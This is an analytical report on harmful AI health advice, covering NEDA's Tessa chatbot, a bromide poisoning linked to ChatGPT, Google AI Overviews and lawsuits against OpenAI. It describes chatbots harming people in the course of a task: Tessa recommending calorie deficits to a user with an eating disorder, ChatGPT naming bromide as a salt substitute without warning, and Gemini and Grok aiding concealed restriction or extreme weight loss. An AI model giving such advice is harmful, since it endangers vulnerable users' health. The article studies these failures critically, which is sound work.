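# Harmful health advice from AI: the Tessa chatbot, a bromide poisoning and Google's AI Overviews

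## What turns bad health advice from an AI into a documented harm?

Health advice from an AI is any reply about symptoms, diet, medicines or treatment that a program selects or writes for the person asking. Three incidents are often cited as proof that such advice can be dangerous. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, took its chatbot Tessa offline after users reported that it had recommended dieting. In 2025 physicians described a man who had poisoned himself by eating sodium bromide in place of table salt after consulting ChatGPT. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, drew public attention in 2024 and again in January 2026 for giving false answers to medical questions.

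The three cases are very unequal as evidence, though writers tend to cite them together. Only the bromide case has a patient with a confirmed injury, but the physicians could not obtain the chatbot's responses. In the Tessa and Google cases, the AI's responses survive.

Many people ask AI for health advice. The usual estimate, about a third of American adults, comes from a poll of 1,343 adults by KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, between 24 February and 2 March 2026. It found that 32% had asked an AI tool or chatbot for advice on their physical or mental health in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in late June, found that 34% ever do so. A quarter of all adults used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide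 whether to see a doctor.

Lower figures mostly reflect narrower questions. West Health (2026), with the pollster Gallup, asked in late 2025 about use in the past 30 days and found one adult in four, or over 66 million people. A second poll by KFF (2026), from May, found 29% using AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. All these counts probably miss some people, since a search engine may show an AI summary to someone who never asked for one.

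### Three ways of producing a reply

A rule-based chatbot matches the user's message to a branch of a decision tree and displays a reply that people wrote in advance. Tessa began this way. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), university researchers drew up a tree of answers to questions about body image, weight and food, and the bot could not depart from its script. Such a program can still pick the wrong branch, or show a line that suits one person and hurts another, but anyone who has the script can find the harmful line and ask its author about it.

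A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in reply to a prompt instead of following a script. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text based on the conversation so far, picks one, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can yield different answers at different times, and anything the user typed earlier changes the probabilities. Developers train models further to give accurate and careful answers, and many chatbots can now search the web. Even so, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that fluency is a property of the model and does not guarantee that an answer is accurate.

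A single product can combine the two designs. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA, added a generative feature, which uses a language model to compose new replies instead of choosing prewritten ones. From then on, some of Tessa's replies had no human author who could be asked about them.

AI Overviews use a third method, in which the search engine retrieves web pages that seem to match the query and a language model writes a short answer from their text. This gives the model material beyond its training and gives the reader links to check. Either step can go wrong. The search engine may retrieve a poor page, or a sound page about a different condition. The model may leave out a qualification on which the advice depended, a danger that DeVerna and colleagues describe as collapsing context-dependent guidance into simplified claims.

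### The five links in a record of harm

Suppose that a system of any of these kinds gives bad advice. To show that the advice hurt somebody, a full record has to establish five things:

1. The system produced the text.
2. A real user saw it, meaning a person who wanted help and not someone testing the product.
3. The user acted on it.
4. An injury followed, of a kind that the action could plausibly cause.
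5. A record exists that lets other people check the first four.

*Potential harm* is advice that could injure someone who followed it, whether or not anyone has. Identifying it requires only the text and a competent medical judgment that the text is dangerous, so an alarming answer is poor evidence that anyone was hurt. *Documented harm* requires an injury to an identified person and a record that links the injury to the output of an AI system. The person need not be named publicly, since physicians know who their patients are even when they conceal their names. Plenty of real injuries may not count as documented harm because nobody recorded them, so a missing record is poor evidence of safety.

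The records people cite cover different parts of this chain. An unaltered screenshot can show that a text appeared on a screen, but little else. It may omit the question or the rest of the answer. Often nobody can reproduce the answer. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) reports that a cancer charity got different summaries when it repeated the same search, and that Google objected that many of the published examples were "incomplete screenshots". The person who took the screenshot may also have been looking for a bad answer. Cass told The Wall Street Journal that many visitors were testing Tessa in the days when the dieting advice came to light.

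A case report, a doctor's published account of one patient, has the opposite strengths. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a blood test for the poisoning and the patient's account of what he had eaten and for how long. A hospital is equipped to establish what a patient did and whether he was injured afterwards. But the physicians' only evidence of what the chatbot wrote was the patient's recollection and their own later experiment with ChatGPT. One patient also cannot show how often such harm occurs.

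An entry in an incident database is weaker evidence than either, since it adds no observation of its own. The AI Incident Database, an online archive, groups press articles and other reports under numbered incidents. It holds 46 reports on Tessa and five on the bromide poisoning, though only the poisoning has a confirmed victim, so the count measures press attention rather than harm. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that uses a language model to summarise each incident and classify the reported harms, but the classifications are only as reliable as the reports. An entry does prove that somebody published the allegation, and it shows the reader where.

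### A harm with no injured person

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has tried to standardize the terms. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates actual from potential harm, much as above. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a harm. The paper's list of harms begins with injury to the health of a person or group. An *AI hazard* is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, and near misses count as hazards. The definition of an incident is broad enough to include psychological harm and indirect causes, but the harm must have occurred.

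The OECD also runs a public monitor that applies these definitions to the news. In January 2026, after the Guardian had investigated Google's health summaries, the monitor added an entry titled *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation*. The entry labels the case an "incident" on the grounds that "the harm is realized and ongoing", and it lists the types of harm as physical injury and physical death.

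Yet the entry, whose label treats the harm as having happened, mentions no injured person, named or unnamed, no hospital and no number of cases. It lists only "consumers" as affected stakeholders. Its evidence consists of inaccurate summaries and experts' warnings that such errors *could* worsen health or increase mortality. Press accounts used the same conditional wording. Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reported specialists' view that one summary, on diet in pancreatic cancer, could raise patients' risk of dying.

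The monitor's procedure makes such a slip easy to understand. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that one OpenAI language model filters clusters of news articles for relevance and a larger one sorts the relevant clusters into incidents and hazards. The models then classify the individual articles, and if these classifications disagree with the cluster's label, the monitor uses the most common one. Another model writes the summary and lists the types of harm, based on three of the articles. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the information and that the entries are not its official views. Anyone who writes that "the OECD found" injuries from AI Overviews is therefore citing a language model's interpretation of news articles.

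The entry claims injury and death, but its evidence shows only that Google's summaries are a potential harm, perhaps a grave one. The stronger argument for the entry's label is scale, since Google answers so many health questions that somebody may well have followed a bad summary and suffered for it. That is an inference about likelihood, however, and the OECD defines an event that could plausibly lead to injury as a hazard. Misinformation could also count as a harm in itself, whatever people do with it. Perset and Aranda allow for this, but they class misinformation under violations of rights, not injury or death.

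### How much stays hidden

Injured people may be missing from such records because nobody is in a position to find them, as DeVerna and colleagues argue. They hold that harm from AI health advice is mostly invisible to the institutions that protect public health. By contrast, they point out, a doctor who advises a patient leaves an entry in a chart. A drug that injures someone can generate an adverse-event report, and such reports accumulate until they reveal a pattern that no single clinician could have seen. A misleading advertisement stays in public view, where a regulator can act on it.

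A conversation with a chatbot usually leaves none of these. The company and the user can see it, but a treating doctor cannot, and companies offer researchers no direct access to such data. The user may also not realise that anything went wrong. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a symptom may never connect the reply with a late diagnosis months afterwards, and so may never report it. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 95% of those who used chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful, which could mean that the advice was good or that users did not notice when it was bad.

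Users can download their ChatGPT histories, and some give them to researchers, so the claim that "no record exists outside the platform" is too strong. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) gathered the histories of 300 people in this way. The files contain both sides of each conversation, with the time and the model used, which is the information that the bromide patient's physicians lacked. They also contain users' ratings of replies, so users have a way to complain to the company, though no public body receives the complaints.

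Other studies use larger collections of conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, and *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines health conversations from donors in the same four countries. For *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues filtered existing datasets of chatbot conversations and obtained 11,000 about health.

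These collections show what the system wrote and that a real person received it. They rarely show what the person did next, and they contain no medical examination. The donors are also an unusual group: those in the four-country study were crowdworkers willing to share their histories for payment, and were unlikely to include anyone whom bad advice had killed or disabled.

Lawsuits come closer to documenting every step from advice to harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports the complaint of Scott Winters, a Florida pastor who spent months asking ChatGPT about worsening symptoms. The complaint alleges that when Winters described tenderness in the groin, ChatGPT called it "not something dangerous", and that other messages encouraged him to keep resting in a recliner. On 13 July 2025 he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lung's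 arteries by clots. Doctors thought his immobility had probably made it worse. The parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose sued OpenAI in May 2026, and their complaint includes chat logs, according to International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs*.

The complaint is a public document that identifies a person, the chatbot's words, an action and an injury. But it is one side's account. The plaintiff's lawyers choose the excerpts, and no court has yet decided whether the advice caused the injury. OpenAI replied to Winters that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that treating chatbots as the full explanation for medical decisions is an oversimplification. Still, a court can test the claim by ordering the full log and hearing medical witnesses, which isn't possible with only a screenshot.

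Conversations with chatbots are less hidden than DeVerna and colleagues suggest, but their argument holds up well for the connection between a conversation and a medical outcome, which remains hidden. They propose that users should have a right of access to their own exchanges, and that harmful ones should go into a reporting system like the one for drugs. OpenAI's export feature already gives ChatGPT users much of this access, but the reporting system does not exist.

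Doctors alone cannot document all of these harms. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had asked an AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but only 42% of those who had asked about their mental health saw a professional. Those who do go may not mention the chatbot, as the bromide patient at first did not. Nobody knows the true rate of harm, but a hypothetical rate of one in 100,000 per month would mean 660 people harmed each month among the 66 million Americans in West Health's estimate. Most would enter the public record only if a physician, lawyer or reporter happened to take an interest.

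## Why did a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders give weight-loss advice?

After researchers tested Tessa, Cass added the generative feature, apparently without asking anyone who treats eating disorders to check its answers. This change explains most of what went wrong in May 2023, when Tessa recommended dieting, but the scripted version had also produced some bad replies.

### The version that researchers tested

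Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online course that used cognitive behavioural techniques to reduce young women's worries about weight and shape. Human moderators improved the course's results but cost too much for large numbers of users. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues tried to automate some of the moderators' work, as they describe in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022). They rewrote the course as Body Positive, an introduction and eight short conversations on subjects such as media images, healthy eating, exercise and bingeing. The company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the chatbot that delivered it.

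Body Positive was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. Those who already had one were screened out by a survey and referred to NEDA's list of treatment providers and its telephone helpline. But only 210 of the 2,409 people in the study completed the survey. The others reached the chatbot through social media.

Seven members of the team read the transcripts every month between December 2019 and May 2020, a total of 52,129 user comments. The most common problem was that Tessa responded badly to answers its designers had not foreseen. It would ask an open question and then display the same encouraging line whatever the user typed. One user, asked when she had felt best about her body, wrote, "When I was underweight and could see my bones". Tessa's reply began "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment when you felt confident". Another user, invited to set a small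 healthy-eating goal, typed "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back.

The team replaced most of the general praise with neutral wording. They also made more use of an algorithm that classified each message as positive, negative or unsure, so that Tessa could give a matching reply. The user who planned not to eat would now have been thanked for thinking about the question. This reply no longer praised the plan but, as Chan and colleagues admit, did not address it either. From 10 March 2020 the team read another 26,305 lines of comments and found only a few minor errors. All this reading took at most 60 hours over six months.

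Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, doubt that Tessa was ever truly rule-based, because it used an algorithm and gave inappropriate replies. Chan and colleagues themselves called it a hybrid. But an algorithm that classifies messages can only choose among replies that people have written. One would expect a fixed script to give the kind of misplaced praise Tessa gave, and the algorithm was part of the effort to correct it.

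The scripted Tessa then did fairly well in a randomised trial. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports on 700 women at high risk, who either used the chatbot or stayed on a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group, though the effect was conventionally small (d = -0.20 at three months and -0.19 at six, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations). The groups did not differ in thin-ideal internalisation, which is how far a woman adopts thinness as her own standard. Overall symptoms of eating disorders improved more with the chatbot at three months (d = -0.29), but by six months the groups no longer differed significantly.

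The most striking result was that women in the chatbot group were more likely to stay free of a clinical eating disorder. Their odds of doing so were 2.37 times those of the waiting-list group at three months (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 4.11) and 2.13 times at six months (1.26 to 3.59). Odds ratios can make a difference sound larger than it is. If 80% of the waiting-list group had stayed well, for example, a ratio of 2.37 would put the chatbot group at about 90%. The intervals are wide, and a comparison with a waiting list cannot show whether Tessa's script was responsible or whether any sort of help would have worked as well. Still, the results were respectable evidence of a modest benefit for women without an eating disorder who followed a fixed course.

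### From release to shutdown

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022 for visitors at risk of an eating disorder. The Wall Street Journal reported that it did not offer the chatbot to people it judged to have one. Later that year Cass carried out what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI.

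This changed how Tessa responded when a user said something the script didn't cover. Chan and colleagues had written replies for such moments, in which Tessa said it had no good answer and steered the user back to the course. These replies made the old Tessa frustrating to talk to, but they would probably have kept it from telling a user how to lose weight, which the new feature could do.

The first known complaint came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who heads a Massachusetts eating-disorder charity. Her screenshots showed Tessa telling her to choose healthy snacks such as fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". NEDA passed them on and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says a similar problem arose in early 2023, this time with the generative feature, and that Cass dealt with it after NEDA reported it. He would not give details, citing privacy, and NEDA's chief executive,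 Liz Thompson, said she did not know which incident he meant.

Meanwhile NEDA was preparing to close its helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used in 2022. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* draws on a recording of a call on 31 March 2023, days after the helpline's staff had notified NEDA of their union. The chair of the board told them that the helpline would wind down "with a transition to Tessa". NEDA denied that the union played any part and cited legal liability and demand so heavy that replies could take six to 11 days. Thompson later said that the closure and the chatbot were separate decisions and that Tessa was never meant as a replacement, which is hard to reconcile with the chair's words. Whatever NEDA intended, people who needed the helpline had reason to try Tessa, including those who already had an eating disorder, whom the original screening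 had sent to the helpline.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who was recovering from anorexia, read about the closure and tried the chatbot over Memorial Day weekend in late May. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* reports that she asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, then asked for its healthy-eating tips, and then asked whether there was a way to lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder". Tessa said yes and recommended a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day to lose one to two pounds a week. Over 35 minutes, it also suggested counting calories and weighing herself daily, according to screenshots described in The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023).

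A doctor might give the same advice to a patient who needed to lose weight for medical reasons. For someone with anorexia, it can make the illness worse, and Maxwell said that following such advice had set off her own eating disorder as a child. Tessa gave the advice as if the context were missing, even though the question included the words "my eating disorder" and the charity's name was on the website. Rauws said that the generated answers came with disclaimers and that in this case the bot had recommended consulting a healthcare provider, but that offers little protection on a page where people had come for help with an eating disorder.

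When Maxwell described the exchange on Instagram, NEDA's vice-president of communications, Sarah Chase, called her description "a flat out lie". Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* (2023) reports that Chase apologised briefly after Maxwell shared the screenshots, then deleted the comments. Chase had earlier told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script". This had been true of the tested version, and Chase may well have believed it still was. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

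### What the charity and the company dispute

Rauws said that the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson said that NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Both statements could be true, since a contract may allow a supplier to upgrade its software without announcing each change. Neither quoted the relevant terms, so outsiders cannot tell what NEDA had agreed to.

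There is better evidence about what NEDA knew, and most of it favours the charity. Chase's denial would make little sense if NEDA had known that its chatbot could give unscripted answers. Cass was also slow to explain. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson quotes Rauws as still trying to work out how "a closed system" had delivered such content. Rauws also did not answer The Wall Street Journal's first question about generative features in Tessa, and confirmed them only in its later report. However, if he is right about the incident in early 2023, somebody at NEDA had seen an answer outside its guidelines months before Maxwell did.

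NEDA was less convincing when it blamed outsiders. In HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023), Thompson said that Tessa had been "attacked" and that Cass had traced the replies to "bad actors" who tried to trick it. Traffic did rise by 600% after the news about the helpline, and some visitors may have been trying to provoke the chatbot. But the replies that made the news came from ordinary questions. Maxwell asked ones she had put to doctors and dietitians for years. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, asked what her patients ask and received the same advice. Rauws himself thanked the people who had "tested the service out of concern".

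The October 2022 text is harder to explain. Rauws called it "pre-scripted language, and not related to generative AI", while Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the research team, said that her team did not write it. Here too, both may be right. Cass's wider platform already supplied Tessa with ready-made modules, such as those for users who swore or seemed suicidal, and the snack advice could have come from a similar stock of lines. This is a guess, and Cass might prefer to blame an old script rather than its new product. If Rauws is correct, though, switching off the generative feature would not have been enough to make Tessa safe, because someone with clinical knowledge also needed to check the scripted lines that the researchers had not written.

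The main technical lesson, which these disputes don't affect, is that the trial tested a different version of Tessa from the one visitors used in 2023. Thompson defended Tessa by citing its "incredibly positive outcomes" in testing, but the women in the trial had not used a feature that generated answers. Sharp, Torous and West warn that results for a rule-based chatbot may not apply to an AI one, and that results for an AI chatbot may not hold after an upgrade. Chan and colleagues had seen a small example of an update causing problems in January 2020, when they added an automatic reminder and found that some users could no longer unsubscribe. They advised reviewing transcripts regularly even after a program was "finalized", in case a later change introduced new faults. When NEDA and Cass explained the failure to the press, neither described any such review of the upgraded Tessa.

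### Twenty-five messages in 25,000

Thompson also defended NEDA by telling VentureBeat that the "off messaging" made up 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages. This matches her statement to The Wall Street Journal that over the holiday weekend Cass had found about 25 messages with unhealthy content, such as instructions to reduce calories.

The division is correct, but the denominator is a poor one because it counts messages exchanged, which seems to include everything users typed. About two-thirds of the messages in the 2019–2020 transcripts were Tessa's. At that proportion, the bad messages would still be only 0.15% of what Tessa produced. Counting by conversation makes more difference. If conversations averaged 20 messages, there were 1,250 of them, and 25 bad messages, each in a different conversation, would have reached 2% of users. The share may be lower, since Maxwell alone received several.

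Nobody has published how often Tessa gave dieting advice to people who asked about weight, which is the figure a clinician would want. Most of the 25,000 messages may have been greetings, complaints or steps in the scripted course, which were unlikely to prompt a diet plan. Maxwell and Conason both asked about weight and got dieting advice, as did others who tried the chatbot after seeing Maxwell's post. This suggests that the rate among those who asked was far above one in a thousand, though people who received harmless answers had less reason to post them.

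Cass also did the count itself, using transcripts that outsiders could not see. It might have missed replies that contained no instructions, such as the praise for being underweight. An error that is rare across all messages can still be serious if it reaches the people least able to ignore it. Wendy Oliver-Pyatt, who runs an eating-disorder treatment company, made this point to The Wall Street Journal, saying that an eating disorder kills someone in the United States every 52 minutes. NEDA seemed to agree, since Thompson told HuffPost that even 0.1% was unacceptable.

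The charity also offered reassurance that some 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaint. (Thompson gave Gizmodo a figure of "more than 2,500".) Ostroff's screenshots, which NEDA itself had passed on seven months earlier, contradict the claim that nobody had complained. Silence from the other users would have been weak evidence that Tessa was safe anyway, because a person with an eating disorder may welcome advice on restricting food.

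Tessa is a well-documented case of potential harm, but none of these accounts identifies anyone it injured. Maxwell and Conason were testing the chatbot and did not follow its advice. Maxwell said that if she had met Tessa while she was ill, "I don't believe I would be here today", which is an informed judgement about what might have happened. The screenshots establish the first of the five links in a record of harm, that the system produced the text. Some of the other people who received the advice may have been seeking help, but no public record shows who they were or what they did next.

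### Chatbots and eating disorders since Tessa

General-purpose chatbots have since made Tessa's mistake easy to repeat, because they answer anyone's questions about diet. Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about the risks, including Fitzsimmons-Craft and Maxwell. *From Symptoms to Systems* sorts the risks they described into seven categories, including help with hiding symptoms and "thinspiration", images or text that glorify thinness. The category closest to Tessa is general advice on diet and health. Such advice might be correct according to the guidelines, Fitzsimmons-Craft said, but "It's just wrong for this population". Another expert gave the example of a doughnut, which is a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but possibly the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia.

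Safety tests can miss this kind of error. Winecoff and Klyman note that the first AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, had a category for eating disorders but explicitly left out dieting advice, so Tessa's replies to Maxwell would probably have passed. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that assesses technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists and found a similar pattern in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still consistently failed to recognise teenagers' mental health conditions.

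It is much less clear how often chatbots give such advice to people with eating disorders. *AI chatbots are helping hide eating disorders and making deepfake 'thinspiration'*, an article on the interview study, said that tools from Google, OpenAI and others "are doling out dieting advice". Winecoff and Klyman state that they did not test this systematically, and they give a handful of examples from late 2024 and 2025. In one, xAI's chatbot Grok gave guidance on extreme weight loss after the user had disclosed an unhealthy intent. In another, Google's Gemini advised on how to conceal restricted eating. These examples show that such failures were possible, though newer models have since replaced the ones involved.

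Evidence from actual users is scarce. Winecoff and Klyman cite a ten-day field study of a language-model chatbot for managing eating disorders, in which participants valued a place to talk without being judged. The chatbot sometimes supported dieting or drew attention to weight, which is worrying because the participants trusted it highly. Burton's *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* describes an experiment on AI meal plans, but teenagers did not write the prompts. A public health researcher told Burton that young people often check such output against other sources, so a bad plan may go unused. In December 2026, Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026) returned to the subject for National Public Radio in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*, whose headline still said only that the advice "could be" making eating disorders worse.

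Specialists who build chatbots for eating disorders have mostly continued to use scripted replies. NEDA said in 2023 that Tessa would return in its rule-based form, but as of July 2026 researchers in the field knew of no public use since the shutdown. The best-tested successor is ED ESSI, an Australian chatbot that gives people on waiting lists for treatment a single 30-minute session. Health professionals and people who had recovered from eating disorders helped design it, and they judged prewritten replies the safest choice.

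Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, randomised 60 such patients to ED ESSI or to web pages on the same topics. Eating disorder symptoms fell further in the chatbot group over three months, and effects across outcomes were small to moderate (d = 0.15 to 0.53). When a place in treatment came up, 28 of 30 chatbot users took it, compared with 21 of 30 in the other group. That difference of seven people needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Web pages are a stricter comparison than the waiting list in Tessa's trial, which offered nothing, and these patients already had an eating disorder. But the trial was small, everyone knew who had received what, and it excluded patients at high medical or psychiatric risk.

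JEM, a rule-based chatbot that teaches people about body image and eating disorders, has been used more widely. If JEM cannot match a user's message to a prewritten answer, it tells them so and shows contact details for crisis services, whereas the upgraded Tessa would have composed a reply. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) covers its first six months in each country, a total of about 8,200 sessions. The 230 people who chose to complete the main survey were mostly satisfied. The study had no control group and did not measure eating disorder symptoms. Users reported no adverse events, but they were anonymous and the researchers could not follow them up, so the lack of reports is only slightly more reassuring than the lack of complaints from NEDA's 5,200 users.

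## Did ChatGPT cause a man's bromide poisoning?

ChatGPT probably gave the man the idea of using bromide, but the surviving evidence does not show that it told him to eat it. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he believed that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had used sodium bromide bought online instead of table salt.

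He was very thirsty but suspicious of any water the staff offered. Within a day he was hearing and seeing things that were not there, and after he tried to escape, the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. He received fluids, electrolytes and risperidone, an antipsychotic drug. His symptoms improved over three weeks in hospital. He came off the drug before he went home and was still well two weeks later.

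### What bromide does in the body

The body handles bromide much like chloride, which combines with sodium to form table salt, because the two are chemically similar. The kidneys filter both out of the blood and then reabsorb most of each. Because the two compete for reabsorption, a person who eats less chloride retains more bromide.

Bromide moves through the chloride channels of nerve cells more easily than chloride does. According to *Bromide*, a review of its use against seizures in animals, the negative charge that builds up inside the cells strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main calming signal. This made bromide salts useful as sedatives and epilepsy drugs, and a century ago people could buy them over the counter for insomnia, "hysteria" and anxiety. Too much bromide causes bromism, whose symptoms include confusion, poor coordination, hallucinations and psychosis. Bromism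 may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century. It became rare after American regulators removed bromide from medicines between 1975 and 1989, though cases still occur, some from dietary supplements.

Doctors knew by 1897 that bromide accumulates in the body. *What Happens to All the Bromides?*, a note from that year, reports measurements showing that patients retained much of each dose for two to three weeks, until the body was saturated. *Salt Starvation in the Bromide Treatment of Epilepsy* (1902) describes how physicians could halve the dose by cutting the table salt in a patient's diet, because chloride competes with bromide. The man who replaced his salt with bromide unknowingly strengthened its effect in the same way.

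Modern measurements make it possible to estimate how much he ate. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025), in *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, an assessment for the European Food Safety Authority, cite a study of healthy volunteers who absorbed about 96% of a dose. Their bodies took about 12 days (285.6 hours) to eliminate half of it. If someone absorbs the same amount every day, the total in the body after *t* days is roughly

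daily amount × 17 × (1 − 0.5^(t/12)),

where 17 is the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2. The total climbs quickly at first and levels off at about 17 days' worth, when the kidneys remove as much each day as the person takes in.

The physicians did not report the patient's weight or daily dose. If he weighed 70 kg and ate 4 g of sodium bromide a day (less than a teaspoon), about 3 g of bromide would reach his blood daily and spread through some 29 litres of body fluid. The concentration would be about 900 mg per litre after 12 days, 1,300 after 24 and 1,750 after 90. His measured level was 1,700. If his lack of chloride doubled the half-life, 2 g a day would have been enough to reach that level. Either dose is plausible for someone salting his food with it.

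For comparison, Bennekou and colleagues describe experiments in which women took 9 mg of bromide per kilogram of body weight a day for 12 weeks. Their brain-wave recordings changed slightly, and their thyroid hormones stayed within normal limits. If the 4 g estimate is right, the patient ate about five times that dose for about as long.

### A negative anion gap

The first clue to the diagnosis was a result that looked impossible. Positive and negative charges in the blood balance, but a routine test measures only some of the ions that carry them. Doctors subtract the main negative ions from sodium, the main positive one, to get the anion gap:

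sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate).

The gap is normally positive, often around 10 mmol per litre, because the blood also contains negative ions that the test leaves out. The patient's was 141 − (126 + 36) = −21. His sodium was normal, but his chloride reading was far above the laboratory's range of 98 to 108.

The chloride reading was false because the laboratory used an ion-selective electrode, which also responds to bromide. The electrode must respond more strongly to bromide than to chloride, since an equal response would have made the gap look normal. The bromide level of 1,700 mg per litre equals 21 mmol per litre. If the patient's other unmeasured ions came to the usual 10, his true chloride was about 141 − 36 − 21 − 10 = 74, which is very low. By this rough estimate, the bromide added about 52 to the chloride reading, or about 2.5 for each mmol of bromide.

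Instruments differ in how much bromide raises their chloride readings. *Severe Withdrawal Symptoms and Pseudohyperchloremia Induced by Bromvalerylurea* cites a ratio of four, which would put this patient's true chloride at an implausible 42. In *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap*, Rayamajhi, Sharma and Iftikhar (2023) confirmed a falsely high reading in another patient by measuring chloride with a colour-based method, which gave a lower result.

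According to the case report, the physicians ruled out other causes of the negative anion gap, consulted poison control and concluded that bromism was the most likely explanation. The patient described what he had been eating only later, as his mind cleared, so the diagnosis did not depend on his account. A bromide test confirmed the diagnosis, with a level more than 230 times the upper reference limit of 7.3 mg per litre. Psychiatric Times (2025) gave the opposite order, writing that the laboratory results did not point to bromism until the patient's exposure became known.

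### From the chatbot to the salt

The man certainly had bromide poisoning, and it almost certainly caused his psychosis. He also had a vitamin B12 deficiency, which can cause psychiatric symptoms and may have made his worse. But his bromide level was extreme, and he had the acne, thirst and unsteadiness typical of bromism.

The only evidence of ChatGPT's involvement is the man's own account. He told the physicians about it while recovering from psychosis, and at first he had not mentioned taking anything. Still, his account of the bromide proved true, and he had no obvious reason to make up the part about ChatGPT. It is reasonable to believe that he consulted ChatGPT and that bromide came up.

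What ChatGPT said about bromide is much less clear. According to the physicians, the man had read that bromide can take the place of chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The quoted words could be part of what he remembered reading, in which case he ignored a hint that the swap was not meant for food. They could also be the physicians' own guess at what the chatbot had meant, in which case he may never have seen such a hint. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* takes them as the physicians' comment, but the grammar allows either reading.

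Judging by the dates, the patient had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, so the physicians tested version 3.5 by asking what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Al-Sibai reports in *Man Follows ChatGPT's Advice and Poisons Himself* that the technology site 404 Media got a similar result, a reply that listed sodium bromide among the possible substitutes and included a request for more context but no warning.

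These tests show that ChatGPT could readily suggest bromide as a replacement for chloride, but they do not show what it told the patient. He may have mentioned food, and a question about salt in cooking might have drawn a different answer from one that mentioned only chloride.

He might also have tried bromide without ChatGPT. He had already decided to give up chloride, after reading about the harms of salt and finding advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and thought of the change as a personal experiment. The common salt substitute, potassium chloride, would have been useless to him because it contains chloride. He could also have learned from a chemistry textbook that bromide resembles chloride. The physicians counter that a medical expert would have been very unlikely to mention sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute. They are surely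 right, and an expert would probably also have talked him out of giving up chloride.

ChatGPT probably contributed to the poisoning by naming a substance when a competent adviser would have stopped him. The physicians claim no more than this. Their title uses the word "influenced", and they write that AI "can potentially contribute" to preventable harm.

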